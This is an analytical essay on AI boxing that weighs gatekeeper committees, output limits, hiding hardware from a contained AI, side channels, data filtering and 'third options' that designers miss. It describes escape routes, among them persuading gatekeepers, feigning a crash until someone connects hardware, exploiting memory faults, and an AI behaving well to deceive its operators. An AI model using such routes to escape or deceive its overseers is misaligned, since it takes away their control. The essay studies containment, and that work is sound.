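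A professional guard would get much more than a paragraph of warning. Training should work best for a simple rule such as "never connect this machine to a network", because the guard can follow it without listening to any arguments. Training helps less when the guard must decide which of the AI's suggestions to act on, and rejecting them all would make the AI useless.

Requiring several gatekeepers to agree is another sensible precaution, but the published games hardly address it. Yudkowsky's rules allow only one gatekeeper, though in 2002 he suggested committees as a variation for others to try. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions were independent, its chance of persuading all three would be 1 in 1,000. But independence is hard to arrange when all three read the same arguments and want the same benefits. One proposal is to add a gatekeeper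 who only reads the transcripts and whom the AI doesn't know about.

The physical lock also has to enforce the committee's rule. If each of the three can open the box alone, the AI needs to persuade only one of them, so adding gatekeepers raises its chance of success to about 27 percent.

Critics of the AI-box experiment also point to prisons. GoteNoSente, a LessWrong user, observes that inmates and guards are in much the same contest every day, and that the inmates nearly always lose. This is better evidence of how responsible people behave when the consequences are real than a few role-plays are. But it applies mainly to persuaders of roughly human ability, and inmates seldom have much to offer. Prisons also don't depend on inmates for advice, which is what an oracle's operators built it to give.

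Prisons also release some inmates early for good behavior. A parole board can base this decision on records of how thousands of similar people behaved after their release. Nobody has such records for superintelligences, and the first mistake could be impossible to recover from.

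## Does hiding the hardware stop an AI from using it?

Output limits and gatekeepers guard only the official channel. Hiding the hardware is supposed to close off the others. The reasoning is that a plan that depends on facts about a particular machine will fail if the AI has those facts wrong, just as even a brilliant burglar can't bring the right tools without knowing which safe is in the building.

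This argument has two gaps. The AI may get facts about the hardware from a source its operators overlooked, such as its training data. Two experiments with electronic circuits also showed that a process can use a machine's physical properties without any information about them.

### What even a superintelligence cannot guess

Suppose that leaving the box requires a 40-bit secret, which the operators picked at random from 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities. If the AI gets 10 bits of evidence about the secret, that evidence can take at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. However the AI reasons, it has one best guess for each form, so there are at most 1,024 secrets it could name. The chance that the real secret is among them is at most 2¹⁰/2⁴⁰ = 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

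The calculation doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence, so the bound holds for a superintelligence too. But it does assume that the secret is random, like a randomly generated password. Hardware isn't random, because operators buy their chips from a handful of manufacturers. If half of all large AI systems ran on the same type of processor, an AI with no evidence could guess its own processor correctly half the time.

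The bound also covers only a single guess. After the most helpful 10 bits of evidence, 2³⁰ possible secrets remain, and an AI that could test a million per second would try them all in about 18 minutes. Cash machines limit guessing by keeping the card after a few wrong PINs. A box would likewise have to limit how often the AI can try something and see whether it worked.

The proposal for information-theoretic boxing turns limits of this kind into a general test. It compares the information an AI has about its surroundings with the information it would need for the easiest possible escape. The box holds as long as the AI has less information than it would need. The AI's information includes everything in its training data and whatever it later receives through sensors and questions.

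The proposal holds that an AI can't steer surroundings it knows too little about. This principle draws on work by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on devices that control a system by observing it, as a thermostat does. They showed that each bit of information such a device gathers lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system. The proposal assumes that the AI draws every conclusion its information allows, so greater intelligence would make no difference.

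Operators can't measure either amount. Even one low-resolution camera might detect vibrations from nearby voices, or magnetic fields in the room. The information needed for an escape is harder still to estimate, for the same reason that Armstrong and O'Rourke had no method for finding the length of the shortest harmful message. It could be small. If one in a thousand of the AI's possible actions led to an escape, ten bits could be enough to pick out such an action.

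A little information can also lead to much more. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a short password that unlocks a long message. Supporters of the proposal point out that the password is useless to an AI that can't reach the message, but this means operators have to control everything the AI could find out, as well as what they tell it. The supporters also suggest a looser version that would withhold only information useful for escaping. They accept that this would be more practical but would give up the guarantee.

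### Can a program find out where it is running?

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, thinks that developers could cut off incoming information with fairly ordinary engineering. His short post *Side-channels* (2022) contrasts an attacker outside a computer with an AI running inside it. The outside attacker can use any physical measurement to learn what the computer is doing, with tools such as a very accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor. The AI has none of these tools if the computer does nothing except compute a mathematical function correctly.

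Long division of 1,001 by 7 takes the same steps and gives 143 wherever it is done, on paper or on a chip, so the steps contain no clue about where the division is taking place. Likewise, an AI that consists entirely of such a calculation goes through identical steps on every machine that performs it correctly, so it can't work out from those steps which machine it is on.

From this davidad concludes that developers could keep an AI built for a specific task from learning any particular facts about, say, human psychology or virology. He sets two conditions:

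- The training data must be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where octopus-like creatures built the AI and atoms obey other laws.
- The sandbox must be *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always give the same results. The AI gets no clock, no network and no source of randomness, and the computer's memory corrects its own errors.

Self-play games of Go meet the condition on data. A simulator that applies Newton's laws to randomly shaped objects nearly meets it, and an AI trained on that simulator could help with engineering, at a somewhat higher risk. But davidad expected neither condition to hold by default, and he called the web collections that developers train on "not careful".

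He makes no such claim about information going *out*. Whatever a computer does disturbs its surroundings a little, and he thinks this is very difficult to suppress completely. Distance helps, but anyone who receives an answer can also see when it arrives, however far away they are. So even if davidad is right about incoming information, the problems of output limits and gatekeepers remain.

Readers of the post raised several objections, one of which concerned rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. A chip that splits a long sum among eight processors leaves similar clues to its design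 in the last digits.

davidad replied that most such conventions are natural enough for alien computers to share, and that developers could filter out the ones that differ between manufacturers. The reader answered that every design choice adds a few bits, and that nobody knows how many the AI would need. This seems right in principle. The program is itself one of the AI's inputs, so the condition on training data has to apply to the program too. Still, rounding reveals something about the type of computer and nothing about virology.

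Another reader brought up hardware faults, such as the memory errors that cosmic rays cause. According to davidad, memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. At the top of both ranges, the expected number of faults in the entire training run is 0.06. A run a hundred times as long might have six. Such errors would also be nearly random, so the AI could learn almost nothing about life on Earth from them.

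A follow-up post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), concludes that an AI would have zero chance of learning virology through side channels. That is too strong, because some faults aren't random. A program's own activity can provoke certain memory errors, and one reader suspected that an AI could use such errors as a makeshift clock. The same reader found the argument a bit circular, because it keeps information out by assuming that operators have removed every source of variation, which is the hard part. davidad conceded that no hardware is perfectly free of faults, but was still "prepared to bet the farm" that an AI would learn no virology this way if its developers made a decent effort. He pointed out that blockchain programs already have to run identically on every computer.

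Today's AI services are far from this. To save time, they process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the resulting rounding differences can build up until the model picks a different word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes tests of 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. A model's accuracy on a mathematics competition changed by up to 9 percent, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model was set to always pick the most likely next token, which should have made its answers identical.

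A model's calculations therefore depend slightly on its hardware and on how many other people are using the service. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an outside attacker could use this variation to learn about a provider's hardware or workload. This would be harder for an AI to do from the inside, because it would need to know what its results would have been on another machine. But the information still enters the model's calculations, and davidad's second condition is meant to prevent that.

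Engineers can remove much of the variation, but doing so slows the computation. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a method that makes results independent of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team then reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent and extended the approach to a form of training. Results with this method still depend on the type of chip. davidad's expectation of "no noticeable performance penalty" looks too optimistic, though a third more computing time would be a small sacrifice for keeping a dangerous AI ignorant of its surroundings.

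### How much could an AI infer from very little?

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky warns against relying on small amounts of data to contain an AI. On an Earth where the average person is very bright, astronomers notice stars changing brightness, one per second, in a pattern that appears to be a message. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph. They work out that the bits form a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and people gradually infer the physics of the universe they come from.

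The senders turn out to be slow and not very clever. Millennia later, they begin teaching the humans simple words. The humans hide how intelligent they are, talk the senders into giving them internet access and then build machines in the senders' world. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the senders after the first conversation. The humans represent a boxed superintelligence, and the senders represent its operators.

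Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. One more bit, he writes, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, which is the principle behind the 2⁻³⁰ bound. But he objects that people who hear there is a limit assume it must be low. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect against. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

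A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim in 2023. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a webcam couldn't detect it. Apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to imagine an enormous unseen object below the picture. A camera aboard an accelerating spaceship would be a simpler explanation.

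According to titotal, more footage wouldn't help much because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Physicists established the laws of gravity by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment they had built for the purpose. The post illustrates this with pictures of an apple and some grass, both made with computer graphics software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

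titotal makes a good case that the AI couldn't confirm general relativity from a few frames. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have thought of it, which is more plausible. The spaceship even helps him a little, since Einstein's own path to the theory began with the observation that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. For a box, the difference between thinking of a hypothesis and confirming it is very important. An AI that can test its ideas freely only has to include the right one among them, while an AI that gets a single attempt has to know which one is right.

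The story is also compatible with davidad's argument. Its pictures show the senders' real world, so they violate his condition on data, and the humans get out only after the senders start talking to them. The story does undermine the hope that a small amount of real-world data must be safe. If the humans learned one new bit of a 40-bit secret from every 100,000 of those 4,194,304 bits, they would learn all 40. But if the secret were a randomly generated password unconnected to the pictures, they could study the pictures forever without learning any of it.

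Armstrong's worry about how much people's questions reveal therefore still applies. Even a set of abstract mathematics problems reveals something about the people who chose them.

### Two circuits that used their surroundings

In the cases so far, the AI had to know something about its machine to exploit it, but two experiments at the University of Sussex show that a process can exploit hardware without such knowledge. Both used an *evolutionary algorithm*, a program that has no concept of a chip, a wire or a radio. It makes random changes to a set of designs, keeps the ones that score best, combines and changes them again, and repeats this many times.

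*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the earlier experiment, which dates from 1996. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip whose connections software can rearrange, and allowed the program only one corner of it, a 10-by-10 grid of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits described each design. The circuit had no clock to time the signals, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to tell apart. Many people thought the task was impossible.

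The program started with 50 random designs, none of which showed any ability to do the task. It loaded each design onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured the output. After about 4,100 generations and more than two weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly, switching cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Thompson then disabled cells by fixing them at a constant value and found that only 32 of the 100 affected the circuit's performance. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit work less well, in one case severely so. They must have affected the other cells in some way that wasn't part of the chip's intended design. Thompson did not establish how, but it may have been through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects between neighboring cells.

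The circuit also depended on the conditions it evolved in. It worked perfectly over the laboratory's ten-degree temperature range, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 percent. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

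The later experiment produced a radio by accident. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz, and in 10 of 20 runs the program found a circuit that came within 1 percent of it.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They picked up and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to pass for an oscillation. This was possible because the scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had found that the search wouldn't get started without this reward.

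Nobody had given the program any information about radio or the computers nearby. Some other circuits in the project worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them remained plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a neighboring workbench.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many more anecdotes in which evolutionary programs surprised their designers. People are more likely to remember and report surprises, so the collection can't show how common they are. But a single radio proves that giving a process no information about its hardware doesn't always stop it from using that hardware. The radio also illustrates, on a small scale, the broader worry about routes that designers fail to foresee.

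These results fit davidad's argument well, though they may seem to refute it. Both programs scored their designs by how real electronics behaved, so the scores carried information about the laboratory into the search. Thompson's program chose parents by rank, and there are about 2²¹⁴ ways to rank 50 designs, so each generation could supply up to 214 bits about the physical chip. Over 4,100 generations, the total could reach about 880,000 bits.

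If Thompson had scored the same designs in a deterministic simulation of ideal logic gates, the program would have gained no information about the real chip, however long it ran. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmers put in, so a search inside one can't produce a sensor for something they left out. A simulated version of one of Bird and Layzell's oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit.

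Withholding physical feedback from a contained AI therefore matters more than withholding the hardware manuals. A developer who rewards an AI for writing programs that run quickly on a real chip gives it measurements of that chip, even without telling it the chip's name. But neither experiment involved an escape. The radio only received signals, and both searches needed thousands of uninterrupted trials. An AI that had to rely on blind trial and error would probably attract attention before it escaped.

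### Models that have already read the manuals

Hiding the hardware is poorly suited to today's language models because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, including processor manuals, operating system source code and research papers on side channels. Operators can still refuse to say which machine a model is running on, but the training data already covers the likely candidates. If there were a hundred equally plausible configurations, fewer than seven bits of information would identify the right one. A model that writes and tests software can get those bits by running programs, because programs behave differently on different machines.

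Asking the model to disregard what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which discusses models limited to the knowledge of an earlier period, notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at a past date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Retraining a model to forget is also difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a capability as extremely hard to remove once the original training has produced it. The remaining option is to keep the model from learning the information in the first place.

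One way to hide the hardware from an AI is to train it only on text written before digital computers existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931. They then gave it a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. It managed only very simple ones. Its most impressive answer reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

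Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, both of which came after the cutoff. Old books can have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Modern AI tools for transcribing scanned pages also tended to insert present-day facts. A rule such as "nothing that bears on computer hardware" is less clear than a date, so it will be harder to enforce.

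Training only on historical text also clearly makes a model less capable. Levine and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on modern web text with the same amount of computing power, and it did better than the historical model on standard tests. Leaving out questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription probably explains some of the rest. In their experiments, text from conventional scanning software gave only 30 percent of the performance of human-transcribed text, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff, likewise reports that very little historical data is available.

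Old text can also teach a model how to persuade people. A model trained only on text from before 1931 knows nothing about modern processors, but it has read thousands of novels, court cases and newspapers. Levine and colleagues even used etiquette guides and letter-writing manuals to teach theirs to converse. Such a model could understand well how to win over a gatekeeper.

Developers can instead use modern text and filter out one subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion weights. The gap in their knowledge persisted through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the missing material. Actively suppressing a subject during training may work even better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text from a smaller model's training data and also repeatedly adjusted the model to predict such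 text less accurately. Retraining it to match an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone.

These results are encouraging for keeping a model ignorant of a subject, but they measure how hard it is for a person to put the knowledge back, and a boxed superintelligence might work it out from what remains. Filters also miss things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an early language model that had learned some basic French, although its training data seemingly contained none. Removing whole documents, on the other hand, discards useful material along with the unwanted passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labeling enough text accurately as the critical difficulty.

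General truths are hard to withhold from a superintelligence because it may be able to work them out for itself. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anybody had built one, and an AI with a library from 1930 might do the same. But it couldn't deduce which of many possible machines it was running on, because that is a particular fact, which only evidence can reveal. Filtering an AI's data can therefore keep particular facts from any reasoner, provided that neither the remaining data nor the hardware gives clues to them.

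Applying such a filter to computer hardware would make a model less useful than applying it to biological weapons, which few customers need to know about. Programming, electronics and much of modern engineering involve knowledge of hardware, so a model without it would be bad at the work that many people want from AI. davidad's stricter condition would also exclude human psychology and biochemistry. An AI trained that way might help design a bridge, but its operators couldn't ask it for a new medicine without first telling it about the human body.

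## Why do unanticipated "third options" undermine the guarantee?

Suppose the operators have limited the AI's output, chosen a stubborn gatekeeper and kept the AI ignorant of its hardware. Each measure closes a route that somebody thought of. The argument from third options, the routes that nobody thought of, has four premises:

1. A box guarantees containment only if no usable route out of it remains.
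2. Designers close the routes on a list, even if they never write the list down.
3. The list comes from their description of the box, and every description leaves something out.
4. An AI that searches better than the designers, or just differently, may find a route in what they left out.

If these premises are true, designers who have closed every escape route on their list still haven't shown that no others remain. That is enough to doubt the guarantee. To predict that the box will fail, one would also have to claim that an open route exists and that the AI will use it before somebody stops it.

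The worry is older than AI boxing. In 1973, Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel. In discussions of AI, the problem is often called "unknown unknowns". *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, an online discussion, is about a superintelligence on a computer with no screen, network or other ordinary output. The person who started it suggested a few ways the AI might still affect the world, mostly through electrical signals or sound, then warned readers not to conclude that everything would be fine if people could "just avoid X, Y, and Z".

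Some readers found the suggestions physically absurd. One pointed out that filters would remove most signals from the power line and that other computers would drown out the rest. Another reader suggested that the AI could appear to have crashed and wait for somebody to connect something to the computer, which would require no unusual physics.

### What designers leave out

Many omissions are mundane. In the same discussion, a programmer predicted that a real project would discover an undocumented wireless chip on one of its circuit boards, or a mouse adapter that could also connect to Wi-Fi. The designers would have understood the physics but worked from an inaccurate list of parts.

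Designers can also overlook something because they take it for granted. A software sandbox relies on the computer's memory to keep stored data unchanged. In 2014, researchers showed that on some common memory chips, a program could alter data it had no permission to touch, just by accessing memory it was allowed to use. The next year, other researchers used this fault to escape a sandbox made for a web browser. The sandbox had checked the program correctly, but its designers had assumed that data in memory would not change unless something wrote to it.

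Testing finds some of these gaps, but it can't cover everything. MIRI quotes a warning that engineers can no longer test every state of a complex system, so however much they test, they can report only that it "appears to be safe". Even a device with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Closing whole categories of routes is better than closing individual ones. One researcher sketched a box in which the operator sits in a glass room surrounded by a vacuum, a concrete shell, another vacuum and a second concrete shell with a metal cage around it to block radio waves. A rise in pressure in either vacuum erases the computer's memory and sets off explosives that destroy the whole structure. The researcher reasoned that information can travel through space only in moving matter, light or gravitational waves,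 and that the design would block or drown out all three.

Blocking every route that uses matter, light or gravity is much stronger than removing a list of gadgets, because it also stops routes that nobody has imagined within those categories. But it still depends on the categories being complete. The researcher accepted this and said that if people ever learned of another way to send information, they would have to shut the system down or change the design. A critic replied that a superintelligence might understand physics better than its keepers do.

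I don't expect an AI to escape through undiscovered physics, and the researcher didn't either. A more ordinary weakness is that the operator eventually leaves the room. The design addresses this by giving the AI no interest in anything that happens after the door opens, so its safety depends on the AI's goals as well as on physical containment.

Every description leaves something out, but the importance of this is easy to overrate. Most of what designers leave out, such as the color of the cables, would not help an AI escape. However, it is difficult to show that none of it would.

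### Why people can't foresee every strategy

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain and the people involved. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over, so the program is uncontainable for the novice only within the game. Being uncontainable in the real world is what makes an AI hard to box.

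People usually fail to anticipate a third option because the AI is more capable than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, though they can be fairly sure of losing.

But even an AI that is less capable than people overall can be unpredictable, because it may search among possibilities that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about programs that surprised their makers. The circuit that worked as a radio fits this explanation, since the program that produced it understood nothing. Operators therefore can't assume they have foreseen an AI's options just because they are smarter than it is.

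In a small enough domain, superior intelligence is no advantage. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, which can be filled in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always get a draw, even against a perfect player. A strict output limit is meant to make the official channel equally simple, so that operators can check every message instead of outthinking the AI.

Yudkowsky adds that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. If an AI playing tic-tac-toe could influence things outside the game through the circuits it runs on, it would have more options than the nine squares. A box has to keep the AI's options small in the real world, where nobody can list them all.

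*Strong cognitive uncontainability* is a more serious problem. The agent knows facts that people don't, and uses them in a strategy that people wouldn't recognize as workable even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it, they wouldn't see why it should cool anything. Even a sketch of every part wouldn't show that the machine works because a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates at low pressure, then releases that heat elsewhere when a compressor raises the pressure and the fluid condenses.

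A reviewer who reads an AI's plan can recognize and stop an escape that merely uses a strategy nobody had thought of, but may approve one that depends on facts the reviewer doesn't know. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick you.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak AIs. He thinks the human mind is the most likely place for an "air conditioner", because people understand it poorly and it has known oddities such as optical illusions. He also argues that if you can work out all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field. That seems too strong as a general rule, because people can check the factors of a large number even when they could never have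 found them. The argument is more convincing for plans whose effects depend on how markets, cells or people will react.

The air conditioner example shows that strong uncontainability is possible, but not how common it is. Someone in the 11th century lacked nearly all the relevant physics. Engineers today understand the physics of wires and chips very well, but they know much less about how millions of lines of software will behave together, and even less about what might persuade a tired colleague.

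### A toy calculation

Suppose a box has 100 escape routes that its designers didn't list, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of working for the AI. The box holds only if all 100 fail, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. So the AI will probably escape, even though each route is very unlikely to work.

The number of routes that the designers did close appears nowhere in this calculation. They may have closed ten or ten thousand, but what matters is how many they missed. Nobody knows that number, and the answer depends heavily on it:

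| Unlisted routes | Box holds if each has a 1% chance | Box holds if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

There may also be no unlisted routes. If the designers think it equally likely that there are none or 100, and that each route would have an independent 1 percent chance of working, then the box has about a 68 percent chance of holding. Fifty of those 68 percentage points come from their guess that the list might be complete, and a guarantee would require them to show that it is.

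Testers can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain in a system. Suppose two testers each find 20 flaws, and 10 of these are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws, which suggests that each finds about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 40. Together they have found 30, so about 10 remain. This method assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is about equally easy to find. The estimate leaves out flaws that neither tester could ever find, which matter most with a superintelligence.

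The assumption that the routes are independent makes an even larger difference. Without it, 100 routes that each have a 1 percent chance of working could leave the box with anywhere from a 0 to a 99 percent chance of holding. The chance is 99 percent if all the routes rely on a single flaw, so that either all of them work or none do. It is zero if exactly one route works and nobody knows which, because each route still has a 1 percent chance but one of them is certain to work.

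Real safeguards often share a weakness. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses safeguards that the research organization RAND considers promising, and gives a reason to doubt each one. The Stuxnet malware has already crossed an *air gap* (a physical separation from outside networks). Limiting bandwidth may fail because an AI may need only a little. Metal shielding and cryptography are both doubted because an AI could manipulate people. An organization that counted those two as independent barriers would overestimate its safety, because one compromised employee might defeat both.

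The 37 percent figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. The calculation shows that when there are many possible failures, at least one can be likely even if each is unlikely, and that designers cannot estimate that likelihood without knowing about the routes they missed.

### Can an argument that names no route be refuted?

Critics of the third-option argument often complain that nobody could prove it wrong. Its supporters either describe no escape route, which leaves nothing to check, or describe one and, once the designers close it, reply that there must be others.

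Aegeus, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum who was skeptical of a story about AI takeover, guessed that its author had left out the crucial step because readers who are shown one breakout strategy might decide they wouldn't fall for it and overlook the strategies they hadn't thought of. Aegeus didn't like this reasoning and wanted at least one intermediate step between plausible advances in AI and an AI that can remake the world at will. That is a reasonable request to make of anyone who predicts a takeover.

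Participants in *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* also disagreed about whether to give examples. One thought that examples would restrict everyone's thinking to those cases. Another answered that simple, accessible loopholes convince people better than unspecified ones. The memory fault of 2014 supports the second view because it shows the danger of unexamined assumptions without speculation.

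Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They direct it at Yudkowsky and Soares's whole case that superintelligence would kill everyone, rather than at boxing in particular, and object that the theory makes no testable predictions about current AI systems. They write that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

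This is a good objection to anyone who says that a box will probably fail only because an escape route might exist. No number of failed escape attempts could rule out a route that nobody has found, so the mere possibility of one can't justify a high probability of failure. A claim that is hard to test in practice may still be true, but the difficulty is a reason not to be confident in it.

The objection doesn't save the guarantee, because designers who guarantee containment have the burden of proof. You can sensibly eat a coworker's cookies without investigating them, but if the coworker guarantees that they contain no trace of nuts, you can ask about every ingredient and what else was in the kitchen. It isn't enough that nobody has found a nut yet. The doubt about the guarantee is also refutable in principle, since the designers could show that their list is complete.

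Claims of zero risk, such as the one about virology in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, are the easiest to undermine, because a single overlooked channel would make them false.

Barnett and colleagues' second argument applies more directly to boxes. People made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, noticing problems and fixing them. They expect AI systems to pass through many levels of ability between harmless and unstoppable, so people should be able to do the same with AI. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. On this view, each escape by a weaker AI adds another route to the designers' list while the damage is still limited.

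MIRI has argued that some problems will appear only once an AI is dangerous, when people may not get another try. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that behaves well to deceive its operators, which he expects to happen at the level of superintelligence. He reasons that if the timing of this problem is typical, about half of the problems of superintelligence will appear later than it does. He is assuming that the timing is typical, and Barnett and colleagues are right that gradual progress would provide many chances to learn. But people would learn from them that the box has held AIs up to the level they have tried, which does not guarantee that it will hold at the next level.

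### Does the argument treat intelligence as magic?

Another common complaint is that "a superintelligence would find a way" explains nothing. A commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a post that proposes experimenting on contained AIs, objects that people imagine a superintelligence without explaining how anyone built it or what problems they had to solve. The commenter argues that these people assume magic from the start, so they shouldn't be surprised when the AI does magical things. The commenter thinks people came to believe in gods in much the same way.

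Any intelligence has limits. For example, it can't reliably guess a random 40-bit secret in one attempt. Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, argues on its blog that some mathematical problems are so hard that they constrain every intelligence, and that people could use them to build boxes no intelligence can escape. It points to cryptography, where an attacker without the key has to solve such a problem to read a message.

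A hard problem blocks only the routes that require solving it. A spy who can't break a cipher may still read the message by stealing the key or looking over the typist's shoulder. Third options are similar ways around an obstacle. The argument doesn't depend on the AI having unlimited powers. The AI only has to find something its designers missed, and human hackers of ordinary ability do this all the time.

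The objection that such escapes amount to magic does count against risk estimates that assume an AI can do whatever the story requires. Anyone who assigns a high probability to an exotic escape should say which physical limits apply and how the AI would get the knowledge and opportunity it needs. But gaps in the designers' knowledge are enough reason to question a guarantee.

Another participant in the discussion of *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* thought experiments on near-human AI were unlikely to be catastrophic, but agreed that descriptions of a system leave things out. In engineering, they wrote, supposedly "provably safe" designs usually aren't safe, because the theoretical model always fails to properly address some aspect of the physical system. They concluded that people should test carefully, add redundancy and limit the damage from failures, as they have with fire, aircraft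 and nuclear power.

### Is this just worrying about film plots?

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) criticized governments for defending against vivid, specific threats, such as crop dusters spreading anthrax or terrorists in scuba gear. A commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* applied his phrase "movie plot threat" to scenarios in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. The commenter thought these scenarios get attention because they are entertaining, and that they divert effort from more general safety work.

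The criticism is fair when applied to a particular escape story, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. A laboratory would be making the mistake Schneier describes if it spent its whole security budget on stopping an AI from turning its circuits into a radio, especially if staff could still carry phones into the room.

But Schneier's main point is much closer to the third-option argument than to the objection. He wrote that security against film plots "only works if we guess right". If a country spends billions protecting its subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. A box has the same weakness if its designers closed only the routes they had imagined.

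Schneier also noted that guarding one target shifts attacks toward others, which makes an intelligent opponent different from an accident. If a warehouse has ten doors that are equally likely to blow open in a storm, locking nine removes 90 percent of the risk, but it may do very little against a burglar who tries every handle. Similarly, how much a box's designers gain by closing another route depends on how good the AI is at finding the remaining ones.

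His remedy was to spend more on measures that work whatever the attackers are planning, such as investigating them, cutting off their money and preparing for emergencies. The equivalent for a box would be to detect and stop an escape without knowing the route in advance. That could reduce the risk from third options considerably, but the designers would still have to show that no escape could be too fast or too quiet for them to notice.

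### Could programmers simply add the missing checks?

Some people with programming experience draw a more hopeful conclusion from the history of break-ins. They point out that a skilled person can always pick a mechanical lock, because its parts need some room to move, but that no law of nature requires software to have holes. A program contains only what people put in it. Apart from cases of stolen or guessed passwords, they argue, every purely software break-in has succeeded only because a check was missing. On this view, a perfect sandbox is possible, and people keep failing to build one because it is extremely hard.

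This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that every box must leak. Each hole may well have a check that would close it, but that doesn't mean the designers of a particular box have added all the checks it needs. People usually learn which check was missing by investigating a break-in, as engineers did after the escapes of 2026, and repairing many holes this way doesn't show that none remain.

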